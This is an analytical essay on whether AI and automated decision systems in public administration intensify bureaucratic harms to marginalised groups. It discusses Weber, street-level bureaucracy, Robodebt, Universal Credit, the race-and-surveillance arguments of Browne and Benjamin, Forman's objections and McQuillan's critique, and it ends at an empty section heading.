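# AI in public administration as super-charged bureaucracy: the critique and the evidence on marginalised groups

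## Bureaucracy, automated decisions and who is most exposed to them

Governments in many countries now use software to help decide who receives benefits, which claims to investigate and which visa applications to examine more closely. Some scholars argue that this software, especially artificial intelligence (AI), strengthens bureaucracies' long-held powers to sort people, keep records on them and decide their cases at a distance. They add that the harm falls mainly on people already disadvantaged by race, poverty, migration status, disability or gender.

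"Super-charged bureaucracy" is a convenient label for this claim. The claim closely resembles what the sociologist Ruha Benjamin calls the New Jim Code, meaning new technology that reproduces racial inequality even though people consider it more objective than what it replaced. Both claims are about old patterns continuing under new technology, so judging them requires some idea of how offices worked before computers.

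### Files, rules and categories

In *Bureaucracy*, the classic account, the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described an organisation of trained, salaried officials who hold offices with fixed duties, answer to a hierarchy, work from written files and follow general rules. They settle business by "calculable rules" and "without regard for persons". This impersonality had a purpose, because in the older forms of government with which Weber contrasted it, a ruler dealt with each matter by personal privilege and favour. He thought bureaucracy technically superior to every other form of organisation, as a machine is to hand production. He mentioned in a parenthesis, as a subject for another place, that the apparatus also gets in the way of handling each case according to its own particulars.

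No real office matches Weber's description, and he did not expect one to. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) explains that he was building an "ideal type", a deliberately pure construct that researchers can compare with actual administrations. He did not intend it as a recommendation.

An office with a million claims cannot consider each person's whole life, so it applies general rules to categories on a form, such as single or couple, employed or unemployed. *Bureaucracy*, an essay by Raso and Adelmant for the research institute Data & Society, argues that agencies have to simplify social reality to govern it, and that they were turning people into data centuries before anyone used the word. Empires systematised information to control territory from afar, and the US Census Bureau used a purpose-built calculating device to speed up its count of 1890. Some of this simplification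 is useful, since a state that does not record disability cannot pay a disability benefit, but it causes problems for people whose circumstances do not fit the categories.

### From the front desk to the system designer

Rules never cover every case, and for most of the twentieth century the staff who met the public filled the gaps. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucracy" for public service in which front-line officials use personal judgement on each case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that the decisions of teachers, police officers and welfare workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". People come to these workers as individuals, but the workers are short of time and money and turn them into clients in a very small number of categories.

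Lipsky recognised that officials could use this discretion unfairly. Housing officials in Boston coached elderly applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, which pushed equally deserving applicants down the queue. Welfare officials in North Carolina apparently told most clients, but not all, of their right to apply for assistance. He also cites a study of a kindergarten where pupils were placed in "ability" groups based on their dress, manner and social background, before any testing. A fair assessment of automated decisions has to compare them with decisions made by officials like these, not by an ideal caseworker with unlimited time.

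*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines what happens when computers take over officials' work. Its main example is the Dutch student grant system, where officials once knew many applicants and had wide discretion. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

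Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s, they did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. By the time Bovens and Zouridis wrote, students were entering their own data and the agency was linking its system to those of the tax authorities and the municipalities. Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage screen-level bureaucracy and the end point system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides routine cases from start to finish.

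Discretion has shifted to system designers, lawyers and IT staff, who have to decide what a vague term in a statute means before it can become code. In the student grants system, they translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, but an administrative court rejected their interpretation of the law. A mistaken definition affects everyone it applies to at once, so it can harm far more people than one prejudiced clerk.

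Bovens and Zouridis nonetheless saw real gains from automation. With software deciding, no official looks out of the window for the student's car, and they cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. Their second example, speeding fines, shows how automation can also remove useful discretion. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this after the automated system arrived in 1990. They also limit their thesis to large agencies that process thousands of cases under "if this, then that" rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

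### Three kinds of automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes an official decision about a person. The label "AI" does little to distinguish these systems. Zajko (2023) notes in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* that people increasingly apply it to any automation, including quite simple procedures. It is more useful to ask how the software produces its output.

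Many systems apply fixed rules written by people. The Dutch student grants worked this way, and so did Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared past benefit payments with tax records to find overpayments. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes its central step as a simple averaging of annual earnings. This averaging involved no machine learning. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and honestly claimed benefit for the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, their earnings are A$1,000 a fortnight, so they seem to have had wages while unemployed and are charged with a debt they don't owe. The scheme sent out debt notices without human oversight and left recipients to prove them wrong. The government had to repay more than A$721 million after the scheme was ruled unlawful, according to *Automating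 public services* (Dent, 2024).

Predictive risk scores come from an algorithm rather than a rule that someone wrote. The algorithm searches records of past cases for patterns that went with an outcome, such as fraud or child neglect, and scores each new case by its predicted chance of the same outcome. Australia's employment services use a profiling tool that estimates a jobseeker's probability of long-term unemployment, and this estimate largely determines how much support the person can get. Officials often still make the final decision, but the scores influence what they pay attention to. Scores can also be harder to dispute than a rule, because the person affected may find no false statement to challenge.

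Language models are trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A government can use one to answer claimants' questions, summarise a case file or draft a letter, and Zajko (2023) mentions chatbots that recommend benefits and help with applications. A language model can affect an outcome without ranking or rejecting anyone, for example by leaving a fact out of a summary that an official relies on to decide a case.

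Zajko doubts that the newer techniques created the main problems. Scholars were writing about suspicion of welfare recipients, opaque decisions and the punishment of marginalised groups long before the current enthusiasm for AI. This supports the part of the critique that says AI continues older bureaucratic practices, but it makes it harder to blame AI in particular.

### Proxies, false positives and indirect discrimination

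An invented example can explain a few terms that arguments about bias in these systems depend on. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, 200 from an ethnic minority and 800 from the majority, and 4 per cent of claims in each group are fraudulent. One postcode is home to 200 of the claimants, 150 from the minority and 50 from the majority, and the fraud rate there is also 4 per cent. The agency's software flags every claimant in that postcode for investigation because earlier investigations found fraud there.

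| Group | Honest claimants | Honest claimants flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 192 | 144 | 75% |
| Majority | 768 | 48 | 6.25% |
| All | 960 | 192 | 20% |

The 192 people wrongly flagged are false positives. They make up 96 per cent of the 200 people flagged and 20 per cent of the 960 honest claimants, so it helps to know which percentage a news story is quoting. Dent reports that two-thirds of the cases flagged by a British system for spotting housing benefit fraud were genuine claims. This is a share of flags, so we cannot tell from it how many honest claimants were not flagged, or which groups the mistakes affected.

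The software holds no data on ethnicity, but the postcode acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. As a result, an honest minority claimant is twelve times as likely to be investigated as an honest majority claimant. The agency catches no more fraud this way, since investigating 200 claimants chosen at random would also have uncovered about eight frauds.

Worse, the agency's records will now show eight frauds in this postcode and none elsewhere, because nobody looked elsewhere. If the software learns from those records, it will rate the same postcode as a higher risk next year, creating a feedback loop.

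Indirect discrimination is the legal term for unjustified disadvantage to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. US law has a similar concept called "disparate impact". An agency may have a defence if it can justify the rule as a reasonable means to a legitimate aim, but this would be hard to argue for a rule that does no better than random selection.

### Who meets these systems most often

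Dent writes that people who rely on state support, have uncertain immigration status or belong to groups that the authorities already treat with suspicion will probably be subject to more automated decisions. She gives no count, but the reasons for expecting this are fairly strong. The oldest, which does not concern software, is Lipsky's observation that the poorer people are, the more likely they are to depend on several public agencies at once, with no private doctor or better school district to turn to.

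Benefits for the poor also require more checking than most dealings with the state. A means test, which limits a benefit to people below some level of income or savings, gives officials a reason to examine a household's finances and keep monitoring them, as Zajko notes. Where software does the checking, every change of job, rent or partner can trigger another automated decision. Migrants without settled status are in a similar position because they need a permission that only the state can grant and may have to request it repeatedly. A citizen with a steady salary faces far fewer such decisions. Greater exposure does not in itself mean harm, and some automated decisions, such as speed camera fines, affect people of every income.

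Exposure to bureaucracy brings administrative burden, which is the time, learning, money and stress involved in dealing with the state. People have to find out that a benefit exists, gather the documents, wait on the phone and live with the uncertainty. Raso and Adelmant argue that these burdens compound for people who deal with several agencies, including lone parents, disabled people, migrants and members of racialised communities. In their account, digital systems shift administrative work more than they remove it.

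Their example is Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The Resolution Foundation's *Listen and learn* projects that 8.5 million working-age adults will eventually live in households that receive it. A claimant fills in a form and proves her identity online, works through a to-do list, books an interview and from then on communicates mainly through an online journal. Each month software calculates her payment from the wages her employer has reported to the tax office. If the employer makes a mistake, staff at the welfare agency cannot correct it. Some people claim by phone instead, and *Qualitative research with Universal Credit telephone claimants* (2023) draws on interviews with people who did so.

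Some of the work that moved to claimants requires expert knowledge. *You reap what you code* (2023), from the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), found that the online claim does not ask whether a person needs payments backdated, or about circumstances that exempt some people under 35 from limits on help with housing costs. Claimants have to know the rules and raise these matters themselves. Challenging a decision is no easier. CPAG's *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) reports that the online account still has no dedicated function for requesting a "mandatory reconsideration", the formal review of a decision.

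Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) drew on 44 interviews for *Universal Credit*, which highlights the burden on recipients in time, money and emotional strain. Interviews can show what this burden is like but cannot establish how common it is. In *Precarious Experiences*, Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa (2024) note a significant overlap between people on income-related benefits and people with poor digital access. They collected their data remotely, so they probably missed those with the worst access.

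Many claimants benefit from digital services. According to Considine and colleagues, jobseekers avoid travel and queues, no longer have appointments that clash with work or childcare, and are spared the humiliation of the job centre, while migrants can use services in their own language.

Norway has gone further, and most parents of newborns there no longer have to claim child benefit. Software finds the child and the parent in government databases and pays the benefit without a form or a caseworker. The law makes this easy because the benefit is payable for every child without a means test, so there is little to verify beyond the birth and who has care of the child. A Universal Credit payment, by contrast, depends on earnings that change from month to month.

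Some Norwegian families must apply for child benefit instead of receiving it automatically. The Norwegian Government's *Child benefit* page says parents must apply if the child is older than six months or if they qualify for a higher rate, as a parent with sole care does. Families divided between Norway and another country in the European Economic Area may also have to apply, and Nav, the welfare agency, must then normally collect information from abroad before it can decide. Université Laval's *L'accès inégal aux services publics en ligne*, a summary of research by Karl Kristian Larsson, treats the remaining paperwork as an extra burden on the citizens whom the automation does not cover. Lone parents and families divided between countries are prominent among them.

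## Surveillance of race and the New Jim Code

Poverty, migration status and family circumstances largely explain who deals with automated systems most often. Simone Browne, who teaches African diaspora studies at the University of Texas at Austin, and Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, make race central to the explanation. Browne traces the surveillance of Black people back to transatlantic slavery. Benjamin examines how software regarded as neutral can perpetuate racial inequality. Neither writes only about government, and many of Benjamin's examples come from shopping and social media, but both study how institutions sort people, record them and judge them from a distance.

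### Lanterns, ledgers and brands

Histories of surveillance often begin with the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in 1786 so that inmates could never be sure whether a guard was watching them. In *Dark Matters*, Browne (2015) considers the slave ship alongside the Panopticon and argues that methods of policing Black life under slavery have informed today's surveillance.

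Browne's plainest example is New York's lantern laws. Sharpas's 1731 *A Law for Regulating Negroes and Slaves in the Night Time* set out an order of the city's Common Council that restricted enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people over fourteen from appearing in the streets later than an hour after sunset. Browne explains in *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters* that they could go out if they carried a lantern with a lit candle or had a white person with them. In *The Surveillance of Blackness*, she told Garcia-Rojas that any white person had the authority to stop someone who broke the rule. The candle showed from a distance that the person carrying it belonged to the category the law restricted, without identifying them by name. Ordinary white residents could check for it themselves, so enforcement did not depend on officials or files.

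The Book of Negroes, a British ledger, lists by name about 3,000 people who had escaped slavery and who left New York in 1783, when the British evacuated the city after the American Revolution. The entries describe people's colour, trade, disabilities and scars, in phrases such as "lame of the left arm" and "3 scars in her face". Slave owners tried to reclaim some of them as property, and the two sides argued their cases at Fraunces Tavern. Greene explains in *Digital Dark Matters*, a review of Browne's book, that former slaves used certificates from a British general as evidence of their freedom. Those who failed to get into the ledger faced detention in New York or return to an owner.

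Browne calls the ledger the first government-issued document to regulate migration between the United States and Canada by explicitly tying the right to travel to marks on the body. She counts these marks as biometric information in the literal sense of body measurement, and Webster University's *Book Review* praises how skilfully she makes the connection. This is a broad use of the term, since a written note of a scar works very differently from a computer's comparison of two fingerprints. In both cases, though, an official checks the body against a record instead of taking the person's word. People also fought to be listed in the ledger, which makes it harder to see such records simply as oppression.

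Slaveholders also branded people with hot irons. Browne studies this practice through runaway notices, a photograph of Wilson Chinn, a branded man from Louisiana, and the diary of Thomas Thistlewood, an English planter in eighteenth-century Jamaica. She argues that a brand made a body identifiable as property that owners could buy and sell. In her word, this history "anticipates" the effects of some modern passports, identity documents and credit databases, which also sort people into groups for different treatment.

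### Racializing surveillance and the white default

Browne calls such practices racializing surveillance, meaning surveillance that draws or hardens racial boundaries, often with discriminatory results. In an example she borrows from the media scholar John Fiske, a Black man who stands talking in the street or passes something to a friend may look suspicious to the police, while a white man who does the same attracts no attention. She pairs the concept with "dark sousveillance", her term for the ways Black people have evaded surveillance and watched those who were watching them.

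The term can cover software that holds no data on race, such as a rule that flags every claimant in a mainly minority postcode. Browne cautions that racializing surveillance changes with time and place, works together with class, gender and sexuality, and is not "the entire story of surveillance".

Browne argues that developers of biometric systems have treated white bodies as the standard, which she calls "prototypical whiteness". A face or fingerprint system enrols people by turning an image of each person into a template, a set of measurements. Later it compares a new image with the template and accepts the match if the two are similar enough. Developers choose the images with which they build and adjust the system, and one built with white bodies as the standard would make more mistakes with everyone else. At a border, a mistake can mean extra questioning or refusal.

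Part of her evidence comes from research reports in the biometrics industry, including one that uses the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise as the prototypical Black man and white man. Such reports are evidence of how some engineers thought about race, but not of how often a particular scanner fails. That would require its error rates for each group, and a fault in one product may be gone by the next version.

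Better accuracy would not answer the whole objection. Browne (2010), in *Digital Epidermalization*, examined how identification systems help to impose race on bodies, an idea she took from the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon. She wrote that she did not aim to "re-ontologize race", that is, to treat race as a real property of bodies that machines should learn to read correctly. Benjamin (2019), in *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to her book *Race After Technology*, describes ethnicity-recognition software that the Russian company NTech Lab advertised for use in shops, healthcare and entertainment. Benjamin points out that it would be especially useful to police and immigration officials. More accurate software could help them single people out more efficiently.

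### From the New Jim Crow to the New Jim Code

The name "New Jim Code" comes from *The New Jim Crow*, a 2010 book by the lawyer Michelle Alexander. Jim Crow was a character in a minstrel show that mocked Black people, and the name became shorthand for legal segregation and oppression in the American South between the 1890s and the 1950s. Alexander argued that mass incarceration, and above all the war on drugs, now works in much the same way. The laws no longer mention race, but they permit discrimination against "criminals", a label that the police and courts attach disproportionately to Black people.

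Much of this discrimination is administrative. *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration* (Forman, 2012) lists what Americans could lose at the time because of a conviction, depending on the state and the offence: the vote, jury service, welfare benefits, food stamps, public housing, student loans and many licensed jobs. It cites an official estimate that 23,000 students lost federal grants because of drug convictions in the 2001–02 academic year. Several agencies excluded people because of a record made by another, and no official had to ask about race.

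Benjamin considers what happens when software incorporates this kind of label. She defines the New Jim Code as technology that reproduces "existing inequities" but has a reputation for being more objective or progressive. The definition excludes both prejudiced tools that everybody distrusts and tools that deserve their reputation for fairness.

She illustrates it with two studies. In one, job applicants with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks from employers than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. In the other, computer scientists at Princeton found that an algorithm trained on text from the internet associated white-sounding names with pleasant words and Black-sounding names with unpleasant ones. An employer who replaced a biased recruiter with such an algorithm might keep the bias while appearing scientific.

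Benjamin also describes race itself as a technology that people developed over centuries to separate and rank one another and make the results seem natural. Alana Lentin's *black sousveillance against prototypical whiteness thinking with simone browne* (2017) finds the same idea in Browne's history, which runs from branding irons to airport security.

The tool can work without a computer. Benjamin's example is a plan by the first Trump administration to impose work requirements on recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. She says some Republican-controlled states made an exception for areas with high unemployment, which sounds fair. But poor Black people in cities would not have qualified, because wealthier suburbs nearby lowered the average unemployment rate. If her account is right, the exception used geography as a proxy for race.

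Engineered inequity, one of Benjamin's four forms of the New Jim Code, explicitly works to amplify hierarchies of race, class and gender. Her chapter on it describes Diversity, Inc., a company whose software sorts people into more than 150 ethnicities for marketing campaigns and creates new ethnic categories on request. The company deliberately writes ethnicity into its code, but its aim is to help clients sell things, so the example fits the definition only loosely.

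Default discrimination comes from designers who ignore the social setting of their work. Benjamin cites a study that fits this description, in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that online searches associated Black names with arrest records much more often than white names. One explanation is that Google's software had learned which advertisements past users clicked on, and so showed everyone advertisements that reflected the prejudices of some users.

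Coded exposure concerns how technology makes people visible. Benjamin describes the problem for racialised groups as being watched but not seen. Her examples include Polaroid cameras, which South Africa's apartheid government used to take photographs for the passbooks that controlled where Black people could go.

Benjamin uses the term "technological benevolence" for products presented as ways to fix bias or reduce harm, such as electronic ankle monitors. Supporters describe the monitors as a more humane alternative to prison, but Benjamin thinks they encode inequity in a different form.

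In his 2020 review of the book for *The Nation*, Stephen Kearse found her "inventive and wide-ranging analyses" galvanising. That range is also a weakness, because a badly targeted advertisement and a wrongly refused benefit do very different amounts of damage, and we can learn little about refused benefits from evidence about advertising.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Benjamin's argument contains at least four claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others:

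- Systems inherit inequality from the data on which people build them.
- An appearance of neutrality protects systems from challenge.
- Attempts to fix bias can deepen it.
- A system can discriminate without anyone intending it to.

To show that a system has inherited unequal data, researchers have to compare people from different groups who are alike in the respect that matters, such as honest claimants, and then trace any gap in their treatment back to the records. A gap in the totals is not enough. Benjamin reports that 87 per cent of the people in California's gang database were Black or Latino, but without knowing who belongs to gangs, we cannot tell how much of the imbalance came from biased recording. Other findings from the same audit are more damaging because they are indisputably errors. The database listed babies under the age of one, some of them as "self-described gang members".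 Some records were not due for removal for more than 100 years, although federal regulations set a limit of five years.

Inherited data cannot explain every harmful system, since Robodebt's averaging rule learned nothing from past cases.

On neutrality, Benjamin argues that coded discrimination is harder to challenge because there is no longer just a "racist boss, banker, or shopkeeper to report". As a precedent, she cites the historian Khalil Muhammad's account of how nineteenth-century writers used statistics to make a supposedly disinterested case for white superiority. Testing Benjamin's claim would require evidence about behaviour, such as whether claimants appeal less often, or judges defer more, when software makes the decision. Automation could also make discrimination easier to challenge. California's auditors could examine the records in the gang database, whereas a police officer's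 private hunches would have left them much less to examine.

Whether a fix has deepened bias depends on what would have happened without it. An ankle monitor is an improvement for someone who would otherwise be in a cell but a new restriction for someone who would otherwise be free, so a critic has to find out who is wearing them. Benjamin claims only that such products "may still end up" reproducing or deepening discrimination, because their designers define fairness too narrowly. Testing this requires comparing results with and without the fix for each group.

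The claim that technology can discriminate without malice is the easiest to establish, since one clear case would be enough, and anyone who accepts the idea of indirect discrimination already accepts something close to it. Benjamin asks readers to judge technology by its outcomes, but she also rejects the excuse that bias is merely "unintentional", and uses a story about Apple to explain why. In 2015, a team was developing speech recognition for Siri, the company's voice assistant, in Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When an employee asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". Somebody in the story had decided whom the product was for, even though nobody set out to harm Black customers. In a government agency, the equivalent evidence would be specifications, minutes and emails that show which users the designers had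 in mind and which errors they were willing to accept.

### Which objections to the Jim Crow analogy carry over

Benjamin borrows from Alexander, so criticisms of Alexander may also apply to Benjamin. James Forman Jr., a Yale law professor and former public defender, opposes mass incarceration and agrees with much of *The New Jim Crow*, but argues that the analogy with Jim Crow distorts the causes and effects of imprisonment.

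Forman complains that Alexander and like-minded writers say a great deal about politicians who exploited racial fear and too little about crime. Reported street crime quadrupled between 1959 and 1971, and the homicide rate doubled between 1963 and 1974. These writers also concentrate on the war on drugs, although only a quarter of prisoners were drug offenders when he wrote, and half were violent offenders.

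This largely applies to public administration too. Benefit fraud and child abuse are real, and agencies buy software partly to find them. Critics still have to explain how an agency without the software should find children in danger. Benjamin allows for motives other than racial control. She writes that a desire for "objectivity, efficiency, profitability, and progress" drives the search for technical fixes, and she treats cost-cutting as an important motive.

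Forman also argues that the analogy hides Black support for harsh policies. In the late 1960s, Black activists in Harlem campaigned for longer sentences for drug dealers. Washington, D.C., was a majority-Black city with considerable control over sentencing in 1982, when its voters approved mandatory minimum sentences for drug dealing by 72 per cent to 28. The city council abolished them for non-violent drug offences twelve years later. Forman (2017) adds in *Black Judges, Black Politicians, Black Prisoners* that wealthier African Americans are more likely to be among the judges and politicians who carry out mass incarceration.

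Browne gives a similar example from the history of surveillance. In 1966, when the police were slow to respond, Marie Van Brittan Brown, a Black nurse in Queens who often worked nights, and her husband designed a home security system with closed-circuit television and a remote-controlled door. Later inventors have cited the patent many times. People who suffer from surveillance may also want protection, and some may want the same technology to provide it. However, a benefit claimant cannot control a risk score the way Brown controlled her camera.

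Benjamin argues that "Black faces in high places" are a normal feature of a society structured by white supremacy, and so are poor evidence that racism has declined. This argument accounts for the judges and politicians better than for the ordinary voters in Washington.

Forman's objection about class may be his most serious for anyone studying welfare. Jim Crow humiliated Black people whether they were rich or poor, but the risk of prison varies widely with education. A Black man born in the late 1960s had a 59 per cent chance of going to prison in his lifetime if he dropped out of high school, and a 5 per cent chance if he attended college. According to a Jotwell review of Forman's article, the comparison with Jim Crow tends to obscure the connections between imprisonment, class and labour. Alexander did recognise that her subject was mainly the poor, and she criticised civil rights organisations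 for prioritising the concerns of the Black middle class.

Wealthy Black families do not claim means-tested benefits, so people are largely selected by class before any software runs. To show that race matters too, researchers have to compare Black and white people in similar financial circumstances. Forman makes an exception for racial profiling, where skin colour routinely matters more than money or education, so his objection applies less to face recognition at an airport.

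He also complains that white prisoners almost disappear from these accounts, although they made up a third of the total. Automated systems also harm many white people, and Australia's averaging rule could catch anyone with uneven earnings. Benjamin's reply to this kind of point is that technologies that harm Black people do not necessarily harm only them, and that what happens to Black people is often an early sign of what will happen more widely. That prediction could be tested by following a particular tool from the first people an agency used it on to the next.

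Finally, Forman worries that the analogy diminishes the original Jim Crow, a system of legal restrictions on all Black people, backed by public and private violence. A wrong risk score is a much smaller harm. Alexander acknowledges important differences between the two periods. Benjamin's definition is more modest than Alexander's thesis, since a technology can reproduce inequality without amounting to a new Jim Crow. Elsewhere, however, she goes further and warns that designers are building a "digital caste system".

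### Old practices and present causes

Browne's history also raises the question of how much a law of 1731 can explain about policing or software today. Often she says only that the methods of slavery anticipated later ones. In her interview with Garcia-Rojas, she goes further and says that the lantern laws show how early the legal framework was in place for "stop-and-frisk", the police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. She also welcomes graduate student Josh Scannell's comparison of the lanterns to the floodlights that New York police shine on certain housing projects at night.

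New York's lantern laws bear a striking resemblance to the city's modern use of light in policing. But New York abolished slavery in 1827, and a historian who wanted to show that the laws shaped modern policing would have to trace the practice through the statutes, court decisions and police manuals in between. Without that work, it remains possible that the authorities used light in both periods because it is useful for watching people. It is also unclear whether slavery influenced Bentham's design for the Panopticon. He had seen slavery first-hand, since he sketched the design during a journey on which he sailed with what he called "18 young negresses (slaves)", but this does not establish an influence.

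Browne's own introduction contains a rival explanation from the sociologist David Lyon, who thinks that organisations install most surveillance for efficiency, productivity, welfare, health or safety, and seldom to control people. An agency with such motives can still produce racial inequality. But if Lyon is right, we cannot infer the purpose of a modern database from the purpose of a slave register.

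Greene defends Browne without insisting on a direct line from brands to face recognition or from lanterns to ankle bracelets. In his reading, she identifies methods of telling groups apart and shows how institutions store and pass on the value they assign to Black lives. He admires the book but finds the chapter on airports the weakest because it abandons the historical approach. He also concedes that Browne does not study any one kind of surveillance at length, but excuses this because she is trying to change the direction of whole fields of research.

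That seems a fair defence, but it means the history is more useful for suggesting questions than for proving a claim. Good questions to ask about a benefits office or a border include who has to prove their identity, who is allowed to check it, and what happens to someone without the right record. An essay in Inquest uses Browne's account of branding to discuss *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, a 2021 California lawsuit whose plaintiffs accuse the company of selling their biometric identities to law enforcement. The comparison may help to explain why the plaintiffs object so strongly, although their case depends on what Clearview did with their images.

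Past events affect present-day scores in specific ways that researchers can test. One is through the files of earlier investigations, and researchers can check how those cases came to the agency's attention. Another is through addresses, which segregation has shaped, and researchers can remove the address and run the scores again. Neither test requires evidence from as far back as 1731. For many systems, the most important history is in the agency's own records from the past ten or twenty years.

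## The argument that AI intensifies bureaucracy

Dan McQuillan, who has a doctorate in particle physics and teaches creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, calls AI "an intensification of what's gone before" in *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI*. He blames discrimination on the way the software calculates as well as on the data, so correcting the bias in an agency's old records would not be enough for him.

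"Super-charged bureaucracy" sums up his position fairly well, but he does not use the phrase. Neither does the political scientist Henry Farrell in *AI as Governance* (2025), a survey of how AI affects markets, bureaucracy and democracy. Farrell comes closest when discussing markets, where he writes that online platforms seem to demonstrate how AI can "supercharge market coordination".

### From abstraction to segregation

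McQuillan moves quickly between sociology, finance and mathematics, so it helps to set out his premises and conclusion in order:

1. Bureaucracies govern by abstraction, reducing people to categories so that officials can act on them from a distance.
2. Machine learning also relies on abstraction and distance, because it turns people into numbers and calculates how far apart the numbers are.
3. The people in charge of both claim to be neutral, and treat bias as a technical fault that audits and better data can fix.
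4. Austerity brings the two together, because governments see AI as a way to do more with less.
5. When an institution hands out benefits and penalties according to these abstract distances, it separates the deserving from the undeserving, which is a form of segregation.
6. AI therefore intensifies the harms of bureaucracy, and better data will not prevent this.

McQuillan takes the idea of distance from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who wrote of "the distance at which human action is able to bring effect". For example, an official can stop the payments of someone she has never met. Machine learning begins with facts that people have turned into numbers, such as a person's age or months out of work. The software makes predictions about past cases, and a formula called a loss function adds up its errors. The software then adjusts its settings to reduce the total, and repeats the process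 many times. The finished model, like an official form, leaves out most of what there is to know about a person.

McQuillan recognises that people value bureaucracy partly because detached officials and rigid rules limit favouritism. But he thinks research on removing bias from datasets is too compatible with this outlook, because it lets a formal audit replace a political argument about the system's purpose.

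His examples of austerity come from several countries. Algorithms have withheld benefit payments in Sweden and discarded poor households' applications for electricity subsidies in Spain. In Austria they have scored jobseekers in a way that he says discriminates against women and disabled people. He also cites Dutch fraud-detection software. However, he concedes that many current welfare algorithms are "clumsy codifications of existing bureaucratic assumptions", and he describes machine learning as the next step. This weakens his case, because such systems do not perform the calculation he blames later in his argument.

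McQuillan also compares risk scores to financial derivatives, whose value depends on an underlying asset. A model combines facts about a parent or claimant into a single risk estimate, which the institution then treats as more real than the person's circumstances. The estimate can also help cause the outcome it predicts. He points to American prisons, where a high risk score can contribute to a longer time in custody, which weakens family ties and job prospects and so makes reoffending more likely. The comparison with finance is weaker than this point about feedback because, as he acknowledges, nobody trades the scores.

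McQuillan relies on Ruha Benjamin for the step from classification to segregation. In *Race After Technology*, she describes race itself as a tool "designed to stratify and sanctify social injustice", and McQuillan adds that AI "constructs the world in the same way". His claim goes well beyond Benjamin's New Jim Code, which allows that a system could deserve its reputation for fairness, because no classifier could deserve one if he is right about the mathematics.

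### Does measuring distance amount to segregation?

McQuillan's strongest claim is that AI systems will automate discrimination "because their core technical operations work that way", and not simply because racist societies are adopting them. His two technical reasons are that classifiers work by calculating distances and that they always produce a label, however poor the evidence.

The distance in a loss function is the gap between a prediction and the actual outcome. If a model gives a jobseeker an 80 per cent chance of long-term unemployment and she finds work at once, the error is 0.8. Training reduces these errors, which is different from pushing groups of people apart. Some methods compare people, for example by giving a new claimant the same label as the most similar past claimants. Logistic regression instead multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and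 converts the total into a probability. Australia's jobseeker profiling tool uses this method, according to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on automation in Australian social services.

He is right that a standard neural network always picks a label. Its last layer converts raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the network picks the label with the largest number. Raw scores of 0.2 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 52 and 48 per cent, so it picks the first label despite the small difference. But the agency decides how to act on that result. It can require a probability of 90 per cent before anyone opens an investigation, or send every uncertain case to a person.

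The larger problem is that "discriminate" has two meanings. A classifier has to discriminate in the sense of telling cases apart, but whether it discriminates against a racial group depends on where the dividing line falls. Software that flags claimants by postcode can separate them largely by ethnicity. If it flagged missing payslips instead, and payslips were missing equally often in every group, it would perform the same kind of calculation and the ethnic gap would disappear. So the conclusion does not follow from the fact that classifiers measure distances.

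A weaker version of the claim still holds. Even with accurate data, a tool can make more mistakes about one group than another if the groups' real prospects differ. The table shows a hypothetical tool that rates jobseekers as high or low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers | 100 | 100 |
| Rated high risk, then unemployed long term | 30 | 10 |
| Rated high risk, but soon found work | 30 | 10 |
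| Rated low risk, then unemployed long term | 4 | 8 |
| Rated low risk, and soon found work | 36 | 72 |
| Share of those who soon found work whom the tool had rated high risk | 45% | 12% |

In both groups, half of the people who get a high rating stay unemployed, so the rating means the same thing. Yet among people who soon find work, those in group A are almost four times as likely to have wrongly received a high rating. *The Automated Welfare State* cites a study that found a similar disparity in practice, where a Flemish tool wrongly classified jobseekers born abroad as high risk 2.6 times as often as others. Farrell notes that trade-offs between different kinds of bias cannot be fully resolved. McQuillan is therefore right that more inclusive training data cannot remove every disparity.

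But the gap in the table comes from a labour market that treats the groups differently, combined with a rating that sorts people crudely. A human caseworker who sorted people into the same two bands with the same accuracy would produce the same figures.

The harm also depends on what the rating is for. *The Automated Welfare State* calls the effect of race on these ratings "either bitter or sweet", because a high rating can either force people into punitive schemes such as work for the dole or give them voluntary access to training that offsets their disadvantage. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers make the final decision about what happens to the jobseeker, whereas in Australia they have little scope to override the tool.

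McQuillan makes a better argument in passing. He accepts that classification is an ordinary part of life but says that it has always reinforced inequalities of power when institutions have used it to distribute "goods and harms". This is a claim about institutions, so testing it means looking at what particular institutions did.

### Thoughtlessness and epistemic injustice

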